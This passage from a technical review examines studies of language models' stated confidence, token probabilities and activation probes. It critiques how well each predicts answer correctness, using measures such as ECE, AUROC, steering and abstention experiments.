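On average, the models gave the reference answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than the plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer more in 22%, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0.55. They could reject absurd answers, giving those borrowed from a different question an average of 18%, but they barely separated the reference answer from a mistake that another model had made. Such mistakes are hard cases by construction, so the AUROC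 would probably be higher with randomly chosen wrong answers.

Spelling had a larger effect than correctness. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the reference form received 11.4 points more than the first alias, although both are correct. The reference form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, and the alias in 18%. Stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how closely the text resembles what the model would have written. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer, and about the same as it gave the reference. This need not be favouritism, because Kim and Kang didn't tell the models who had written the answers, and a model would rate a wrong answer that it judges to be correct highly whoever wrote it.

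In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) varied whether an answer appeared to come from the user or the model. They placed the same answer in either a user turn or an assistant turn of a chat, then asked the model how confident it was in the answer. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions.

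Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages, and 26.8 for phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" appears to be the average for phrases. The increase varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points, while Qwen3 30B's confidence rose by 46.1 points when expressed in phrases.

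Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but they count an answer as the model's "own" if it appears in the assistant's turn, even if the model didn't choose it. They placed each of the four options there, one at a time, so the model had not chosen most of the answers. The effect comes from the answer's position in the conversation.

One suggested method is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.179 on average. Three of every four options in the test were wrong, so a calibrated model would have averaged 25% confidence, and anything that lowered all of an overconfident model's ratings would also have lowered its ECE. The method helps against overconfidence, but the lower ECE doesn't show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

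### Round numbers and the rating scale

Models that prefer round numbers are often overconfident too, because the numbers they favour are near the top of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a later version of *Rescaling confidence*, tested six models on MMLU, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

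Dai and Wang then changed the scale, telling the model each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered closer to the top, although a model following the instructions would have spread them over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4% of the ordinary scale but only 7.2% of the shortened one. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18.3% of Gemini's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, and about 65% were multiples of five. The ratings evidently depend on habits about which numbers to write, as well as on any assessment of the answer.

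Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. It lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054 when measured with ten bins of equal width. With bins that each held the same number of answers, ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048, so most of the gain came from how the clustered ratings were binned. For Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, ECE measured with these equal-count bins fell from 0.078 to 0.075.

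They also cite the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$, which rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Maverick. But they calculate both quantities from confidence and correctness, the same shortcut that Cacioli withdrew because it pushes the ratio toward 1. A scale from 0 to 20 may well be better, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the scale affects the ratings.

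### Screening for response style

Some models use so little of the confidence scale that their ratings reflect habit more than any particular answer. Psychologists call similar habits in people response styles, such as agreeing with every statement on a questionnaire or denying every symptom. Clinical questionnaires include validity scales to detect these habits before anyone interprets the other results.

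Cacioli's *Measurement theory for language models* describes a screen based on two such questionnaires, the PAI and the MMPI-3. The screen counts a model's correct and wrong answers at high and low confidence, and three indices are calculated from these counts. The screen then classifies the model as Valid, Indeterminate or Invalid, using the indices along with checks for fixed responding and for whether confidence varies from question to question. If a model gives high confidence to 98 of 100 answers, for example, only two answers are left for measuring how often it is correct at low confidence. The classification becomes stable with 100 to 150 questions.

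Cacioli developed the screen on 20 models. Each model answered 524 questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The screen classed four models as Invalid. In a test of how well confidence selected answers to keep, Valid models averaged an AUROC of 0.624 and Invalid models 0.357. Some of this agreement is built in, because the tiers and the AUROC both depend on how confidence relates to correctness. A check that repeatedly split the data in half still found a large difference between tiers, so chance patterns in one set of answers can't explain all of the difference.

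The Invalid tier combines two different failures. Some ratings are nearly constant and contain almost no information. Others are reversed, like those of DeepSeek-R1, which was right on 85.3% of all questions but only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. Negating the score could make reversed ratings useful, but it can't help with near-constant ones.

In a later study, Cacioli applied the screen to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 524 trivia questions. All seven were Invalid, and on average 91.7% of their ratings were at the top of the scale. When the models were offered ten verbal categories instead of numbers, most stopped answering the questions properly, and their accuracy fell from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2%.

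Despite these failures, small models may still state useful confidence under other conditions. Kim and Kang's models were similar in size, but their stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 with a different prompt and mix of questions. Cacioli treats validity as a property of the combination of model, prompt and task, so a model that fails with one prompt may pass with another.

### Rating the alternatives as well

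The wrong answers in Kim and Kang's experiment suggest that unreliable ratings can be detected by asking the model about several incompatible answers and checking whether it accepts them all. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) built a method called DINCO on this idea in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They suspect that naming a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little information about the subject. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in competing answers was typically higher for questions it had answered wrongly, which is consistent with this explanation.

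DINCO has the model generate alternatives to its answer, then rate its confidence in each candidate, including the original answer, in a separate prompt. Suppose the question is who was the third US president, and the model gives 0.9 to "Thomas Jefferson", 0.6 to "James Madison" and 0.3 to "James Monroe". Only one can be correct, but the ratings add up to 1.8. DINCO divides by this total, which lowers the confidence in Jefferson to 0.5. Separate prompts matter because a model shown all the options together can use arithmetic to make its ratings add up to 1.

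The full formula also allows for alternatives that overlap. If $f(c_0)$ is the rating of the original answer and $f(c)$ the rating of an alternative, the divisor is

$$\beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

and the normalized confidence is $f(c_0)/\beta$. A separate language model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another supplies the two weights. The first weight is small for an alternative that repeats others, and the second is small for one that doesn't contradict the original answer, such as "T. Jefferson". The divisor is never below 1, so the method can't raise a low rating. Finally, DINCO averages the normalized confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original. If three of five samples say Jefferson, the final score is (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55.

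Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for large models. DINCO lowered the ECE from 0.547 to 0.089 and raised the AUROC from 0.644 to 0.786. The ratings in this test were P(True) scores, which come from token probabilities, although the paper calls them verbalized confidence.

The results were mixed when confidence came from numbers the model stated. The comparison method asked for several guesses in one reply, each with a probability. On GPT-4.1, DINCO had less than half the ECE of that method (0.161 against 0.338) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.632). On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DINCO did better on both, with an ECE of 0.079 against 0.535 and an AUROC of 0.697 against 0.566.

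Normalization can change AUROC because the divisor differs between questions. It lowers the scores on questions where the model gives high confidence to almost any answer. But competing answers to the same question have roughly the same divisor, so their order hardly changes. A model that rates a plausible wrong answer above the right one will still do so after normalization.

### ECE and AUROC side by side

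The table compares stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens when a study measured both. For Kim and Kang's models, the token probabilities come from the prompt that produced the answers.

| Model | Questions | Stated: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Token: ECE | Token: AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.88 | – | – | Dai and Wang |
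| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same | 0.15 | 0.79 (doubtful) | – | – | Dai and Wang |
| Llama 4 Maverick | same | 0.11 | 0.84 | – | – | Dai and Wang |
| Qwen3-235B | same | 0.13 | 0.82 | – | – | Dai and Wang |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.263 | 0.800 | Wang and Stengel-Eskin |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.098 | 0.773 | Wang and Stengel-Eskin |
| Five open models, 7–9B | Four datasets | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.308 | 0.757 | Kim and Kang |

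The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent models here, look much better than those for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the older models answered questions chosen for their difficulty, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to progress.

The AUROC for Gemini 3.1 Pro also conflicts with other numbers in the same paper. Its overall accuracy was 78%, and it gave a confidence of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, of which 79% were correct. Out of every 100 answers, then, about 54 correct and 14 wrong ones were tied at 100, and 24 correct and 8 wrong ones had lower confidence. Even if the model ranked the lower group perfectly, the AUROC would be (0.5 × 54 × 14 + 54 × 8 + 24 × 8) / (78 × 22), or 0.58. Repeating the calculation for each dataset raises the limit only to about 0.62, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The accuracies on GSM8K,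 78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini, are also surprisingly low for such capable models, and the whole set of results needs independent confirmation.

Token probabilities have the advantage in the last three rows, but in Kim and Kang's experiment that advantage depends on the text placed before the answer. After the bare question, the token score's average AUROC was 0.568, well below that of stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better method changed between the bare question and the original prompt, with confidence intervals supporting a clear winner both times. Most of the shift in AUROC came from adding an instruction to give only a short answer, before any mention of confidence. A claim that token probabilities beat stated confidence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the full prompt.

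### Confidence as willingness to commit

Stated confidence may mainly reflect whether the model will commit to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this by asking for a rating and a decision separately. The model first answered a question. In a second prompt, it rated how likely the answer was to be correct, using either ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. In a third prompt, which didn't show the rating, it decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

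Without reasoning first, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered 2,000 factual questions from a four-option version of SimpleQA and 500 harder ones from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence score, one for telling correct answers from wrong ones and one for telling answers the model kept from those it withheld. When models rated their confidence in categories, the AUROC for kept versus withheld answers was higher in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. For four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, the median difference for stated confidence was 0.16 across four benchmarks.

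This difference alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a model honestly estimates its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but still predicts correctness imperfectly because some answers at 80% are wrong. Kumaran recognizes this and tries to separate the two explanations by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. If $v$ is the stated confidence and $t$ the token-probability confidence, a linear regression gives a residual

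$$r = v - (a + bt)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. The same procedure in reverse removes stated confidence from the token probabilities. The table gives the median AUROCs for the eight combinations, using the ratings in categories.

| Score | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, token probability removed | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, stated confidence removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

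The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted the decision but had almost no relation to correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a component that is tied to commitment and isn't just a noisy estimate of correctness.

Probes on Gemma 4's activations gave a similar result. They read the residual stream immediately after the answer, before the model saw the abstention prompt. They predicted its later abstention decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

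Kumaran then used steering to test whether activity related to stated confidence can affect the decision to abstain. He built one vector from the 100 answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 100 with the lowest, using the same subtraction as Kumaran and colleagues, and a second vector from token probabilities. The two vectors partly overlapped, so he removed the shared component from each. On 200 test questions, he added the remaining stated-confidence vector to Gemma 4's activations just before the model decided. Steering toward low confidence increased abstention, and steering toward high confidence reduced it by less, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

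Errors in a model's estimate of its own correctness would produce the same pattern in these measurements as a separate willingness to commit. Kumaran argues that if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. But that is true only if the noise doesn't also affect the decision to abstain. Suppose the model underestimates its chance of being right on one answer by 20 points for no good reason. It will rate that answer too low and will also be more likely to withhold it. Removing the accurate part of the estimate leaves the error, which predicts abstention but not correctness.

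In some combinations the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, reaching 0.40 in one case, and Kumaran treats this reversal as especially strong evidence. But the subtraction alone can produce a reversal. If stated confidence and token probability share something unrelated to correctness, the regression subtracts more token probability because of it, which can remove more information about correctness than the stated confidence contained.

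The prompts also make a close match between rating and decision more likely. The model sees the question and its previous answer both when it rates its confidence and when it makes the decision, whereas the token probability is measured as the model answers. Kim and Kang's results show that such a change of context can reorder the scores. P(True) would be a fairer comparison than the token probability if it were read from a prompt that shows the previous answer.

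Steering with the vector from token probabilities changed abstention too, so the decision to abstain isn't sensitive only to stated confidence. Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4, because the two vectors in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate cleanly.

A defender of stated confidence can point to its practical use in reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. Token probabilities work poorly in these models because much of the uncertainty has disappeared by the time they write the final answer. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence contains information about correctness, and still calls it a kind of confidence. But its AUROC for correctness ranged only from 0.51 to 0.77 across all eight models.

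Changing the penalty for a mistake could help separate the two explanations. Prompting a model with a heavy penalty for wrong answers should make it abstain more often without changing its chance of being right. If its rating falls as abstention rises, that would support Kumaran's account, and if the rating holds steady, that would support the defender's.

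## Reading confidence with trained probes

A researcher can train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct, instead of asking the model how confident it is. This leaves the language model unchanged, unlike Kadavath and colleagues' method for P(IK). Several studies have found that a probe's score is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and some conclude that the activations encode how likely the answer is to be right even though the stated confidence doesn't reflect it. The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the AUROCs of probes for correctness ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

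### How to train and test a probe

The researcher first chooses the token at which to read the activations. Activations at the last token of the question can reflect only the question and any earlier instructions. Those just before the answer can also reflect any answer options or reasoning that came in between, and those after the answer can reflect the answer itself. A probe at the end of the question therefore predicts whether the model will succeed, while a probe after the answer evaluates what the model has already written.

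Next, the researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, saves the activation $h_i$ at the chosen position in each candidate layer, and marks each answer as correct ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$). The simplest probe needs only the mean activation of the correct group, $\mu_+$, and that of the wrong group, $\mu_-$. The vector from one mean to the other gives the direction:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad s(h) = \frac{w \cdot (h - m)}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)$$

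In two dimensions, suppose the activations for correct answers average (4, 3) and those for wrong answers average (1, −1). Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint $m$ is (2.5, 1). A new activation of (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, which puts it on the correct-answer side of the midpoint.

Regularized logistic regression is the usual alternative. It models the probability of a correct answer as $p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and finds the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimize

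$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\bigl(1-p(h_i)\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part penalizes confident mistakes and the second penalizes large weights. Without the second part, a probe with several thousand weights can fit a few thousand answers perfectly, including patterns that arise by chance. The researcher chooses the penalty strength, $\lambda$, using validation data. A difference of means has nothing to tune, but it ignores how much each entry of the activation varies. An entry that varies widely with the topic of the question adds noise to every difference-of-means score, whereas logistic regression can give that entry a small weight.

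The labels fix the sign, because subtracting wrong from correct makes higher scores mean "more like the correct answers". The researcher must also choose the layer using training or validation data. If an 80-layer model is tested at every layer, some layers may score well by chance, so the best AUROC on the test questions will be somewhat too high. After making these choices, the researcher scores the held-out questions and calculates the AUROC.

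Many studies use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds and tests the probe on each fold after training it on the others. If the model answered each question several times, all the answers to a question must stay in the same fold. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 questions and reads the activation at the end of the question. The model hasn't started answering yet, so all ten answers share the same activation. If the researcher splits the answers at random, nearly every test activation also appears in the training data. A linear probe with several thousand weights can generally fit any labels for 100 distinct activations, so if the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the AUROC will be close to 1. This would happen even if a coin toss had decided which questions the model got right. Activations read after the answer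 are not identical, but they still contain enough information about the question for the probe to recognize it.

With ten answers to each of 302 questions, the researcher should also resample whole questions when calculating a confidence interval, because the 3,020 answers are not independent tests.

Platt scaling can convert a difference-of-means score into a probability. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits the best step function that never decreases. If five answers in increasing order of score are wrong, correct, wrong, correct and correct, it merges the second and third because they are in the wrong order, and assigns probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Both methods need answers that the probe didn't train on, because a probe separates its training answers too well, which would make the probabilities too extreme. Logistic regression produces a probability directly, but that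 probability reflects the model's accuracy on the training data. If the model was right 60% of the time there and is right only 30% of the time on new questions, the probabilities will be too high even if the probe still ranks the answers well.

### Predicting success from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-means probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. For each model, they chose a layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions and tested it on five further datasets. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a logistic regression whose only input was an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives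 the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Question text, trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
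| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the question text predicted success better than the activations did in five of the six models. A more flexible classifier based on decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90 from the text alone and beat the probe in all six. A good AUROC on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything like self-assessment.

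The stronger evidence is that the probe usually transferred to new factual questions while the text classifiers got much worse. One exception was simple arithmetic, where Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.913 against 0.835). Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal about the model's own competence that the question text lacks. But their comparison changes the type of classifier as well as its input. A difference of means is less able to fit quirks of the trivia questions, so it might transfer better with either input. Fitting a difference of means to the text embeddings would separate the two explanations.

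The direction may partly track how familiar the names in a question are. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Familiarity would help predict correctness on questions about people and cities, but much less on a GSM8K problem about someone selling clips to her friends. It is relevant to confidence because a model is usually more accurate about people who appear often in its training data, but a measure of familiarity can't detect a mistake about a famous person.

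Some models sometimes answered "I don't know", and the questions that got this reply had especially low scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction captures confidence. But they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, so these replies helped determine the low end of the direction.

The directions trained on trivia worked on simple sums, so their failure on GSM8K doesn't extend to all arithmetic. The activations do contain some useful information about GSM8K, since directions trained on it classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with about 50% for those trained on trivia. The models answered only 10.7% to 44.3% of GSM8K questions correctly, far below what such models achieve when they write out their working, so they probably wrote little or none. Success on a problem with several steps may also depend on calculations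 that the model hasn't begun when it reaches the end of the question.

A probe's threshold may not transfer to a new type of question even when its ranking does. For Ministral 8B, a direction trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.840 on cities, but its classification accuracy on cities was only 0.500 when the threshold was also chosen on trivia. A direction and threshold trained on cities reached 0.774. Getting probabilities for a new type of question will usually require some marked answers to questions of that type.

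### Better calibration with the same discrimination

The clearest comparison between a probe and stated confidence comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The model is told that it will be scored by the Brier rule, and its prompt usually includes retrieved news articles. It reasons, gives an answer and states a probability. On 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions, the probe's ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probability.

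This probe is more complicated than a single direction. It reads many token positions in layer 21, which form a matrix $X$ with one row per position, and computes

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and training determines the two small matrices $L$ and $R$. The result records which pairs of learned features tend to be active together, and a linear layer turns it into a score. Sarfati and colleagues preferred it to a probe that takes a weighted average over positions, which discriminated about as well but was overconfident.

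The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability, so the probe's advantage was all in calibration. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were correct 44% of the time. A researcher could correct this without using activations, by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. The probe was trained on forecasts labeled right or wrong, but the stated probability was not adjusted using such labels, so a fair comparison would recalibrate the stated probability first.

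Sarfati and colleagues made that comparison on competition mathematics. They trained probes on 3,999 questions from the MATH dataset and tested them on four attempts at each of 145 harder competition questions. Each probe read the activation after the model's working, immediately before the final answer. In a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities. But its ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 for stated confidence after isotonic regression. In the original Qwen3-8B, the probe beat the best alternatives on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270.

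The probe was also better at discrimination on forecasts by two GLM models, with an AUROC of 0.768 against 0.669 for the stated probability in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.783 against 0.691 in GLM-4.5-Air. However, these probes read the model's reasoning, which sometimes contains a draft answer or probability. After the researchers removed such cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

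A forecasting probe may also be detecting how helpful the articles are. Eternis-Forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions whose articles contained the correct answer, but on only 26% to 33% of the others. If a tenth of the questions had the answer in their articles, and accuracy was 90% on those and 30% on the rest, a score that detected only whether the articles contained the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Such a score would help someone decide which forecasts to trust, but it would reflect the evidence in the prompt more than the model's assessment of its own answer.

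### Whether accuracy and stated confidence share a direction

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that even if a model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, its stated confidence might be wrong because it doesn't come from that estimate. They experimented on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model solved a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated. Both probes used ridge regression, which fits a number instead of a yes-or-no label and penalizes large weights. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions.

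The directions found by the accuracy and confidence probes were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. However, the accuracy probe used activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution, while the confidence probe's prompt asked only for a rating. Two probes for the same quantity might also differ if they came from different prompts, particularly since many sets of weights can predict almost equally well.

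Miao and Ungar address part of this problem in an appendix, where they use matched activations and ten directions for each quantity. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a new probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Stated confidence therefore doesn't depend on the directions that best predict accuracy, at least in this model.

Perpendicular directions can still give closely related scores. If every activation in a two-dimensional space lies on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), its projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equal. In general, the covariance between the scores on directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ is $d_1^\top \Sigma\, d_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and it can be large even when $d_1 \cdot d_2$ is zero. In Miao and Ungar's data, the most closely related combinations of accuracy and confidence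 directions had correlations of up to 0.40, so the two signals are different but not completely independent.

The angle also depends on the method. With difference-of-means directions instead of ridge probes, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it had to give both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But they ask for the rating first and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so some other difference between the prompts may be responsible.

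As a remedy, they steer the stated confidence toward the accuracy probe's estimate on each question. On MATH, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The result shows that a researcher can control the number a model states, but not that the model has gained access to its own accuracy, because the external probe supplies the target. Displaying the probe's estimate directly would also be easier than steering the model to state it.

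### Confidence stored just after the answer

Other experiments have traced the stated confidence rating to an earlier point in the text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the later request. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to the rating before the request.

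Steering at the line break raised and lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model is about to write its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence answer lowered the rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. To control for the disruption that any copying causes, the researchers also copied activations between answers with similar confidence.

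The next experiment stopped the final colon from attending to (taking information from) chosen earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed the first token of up to about 21% of ratings, while blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. These partial effects suggest that the line break is one of several places that hold the information.

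The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8.4% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained considerably more. So in this experiment, stated confidence came from an internal state that the model formed as it processed the answer. That state is not necessarily an accurate estimate of correctness. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for token probabilities.

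### Why the studies disagree

In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, probes predicted correctness much less well. They also probed Gemma 3 27B, using activations from just before the answer on 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA. The probes explained 58% of the variance in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The probe at the best layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, below the 0.62 for token probabilities.

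| Study | Where the probe reads | Questions | Probe AUROC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | End of the question | Open trivia | 0.73–0.83 | Stated: 0.50–0.64 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Late in the reasoning | News forecasts | 0.756 | Stated: 0.758 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | After the working, before the answer | Competition mathematics | 0.894 and 0.929 | Token: 0.752 and 0.865 |
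| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention study | After the options, before the answer | Four-option SimpleQA | 0.59 | Token: 0.62 |

The token position where a probe reads activations probably matters most in mathematics, because activations at the end of the working can reflect whether the calculation went smoothly, while those at the end of the question can't. Position seems to matter less in forecasting, where probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. In the abstention study, which used multiple-choice questions, activations at the end of the question, before the options, barely predicted either kind of confidence, although the same position had worked for open trivia.

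Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest, and so gets 55% right. A score that perfectly identified the answers the model knew would have an AUROC of only 0.86, because 15 of every 55 correct answers would be guesses that no score could distinguish from wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice for this reason. But guessing can't explain a fall to 0.59, and GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the same kind of questions.

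The dataset is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Even without a probe, Gemma 3 27B's token probabilities had a much higher AUROC on open trivia (0.75) than on four-option SimpleQA (0.62). Trivia questions range from well-known facts to obscure ones, and Xia and colleagues' simulation showed that a score that measures only difficulty can do well on such a mixture. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard, so they vary less in difficulty and such a score should be less useful.

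The size of the training set may also contribute, since 1,000 questions is few for a probe with several thousand weights. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that about 2,560 questions were enough to match their full training set, though their simpler probe performed well with 160. A single experiment that varied the position, the answer format and the dataset separately in one model would be more informative than further comparisons between studies.

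### "The model knows but does not say"

Miao and Ungar describe miscalibrated stated confidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", and Sarfati and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A successful probe establishes that the activations contain information about correctness. The claim also requires that the model uses this information as an estimate of its own accuracy and that its stated confidence leaves the information out, and the probe establishes neither.

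A probe can combine features that the model never combines. Suppose the activations represent whether a question is about the nineteenth century and whether it asks for a date, because the model needs both to answer, but the model often gets nineteenth-century dates wrong. A probe trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect will learn to give such questions a low score. The probe learned from the labels that this combination leads to mistakes, and the model may not represent this link at all. Control tasks, which train a probe on meaningless labels, can measure how much a probe can learn by itself, but not whether the model uses what the probe found.

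The experiments on stored confidence give reason for caution. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could decode correctness from several token positions where steering had no effect on the rating, including the token just after the line break. Miao and Ungar changed the model's stated confidence by steering along the stated-confidence direction, but they used the accuracy direction only for reading. In the abstention study, once the researchers accounted for stated and token-probability confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention with an AUROC of just 0.51, so any hidden estimate of its accuracy that Gemma had did not detectably affect whether it answered.

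The third part of the claim fails for Eternis-Forecaster on its main test set, where the stated probability discriminated as well as the probe did but was on the wrong scale. GLM-4.5-Air is a better example of a real gap, because its probe still discriminated better than its stated probability after the researchers removed forecasts with leaked probabilities. However, that probe was trained on 11,835 labeled forecasts. Training a classifier on the same forecasts, using only the text of the prompt and reasoning, would show how much of the probe's advantage came from the labels.

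To test whether a model uses an accuracy signal, a researcher could remove the probe's direction from the activations, or steer along it, and see whether the model's stated confidence or abstention rate changes. If neither changes, it is more accurate to say only that the model's mistakes can be predicted from its activations. If either changes, the model uses something along that direction, but that something could be the model's own assessment of its answer, which may be wrong.

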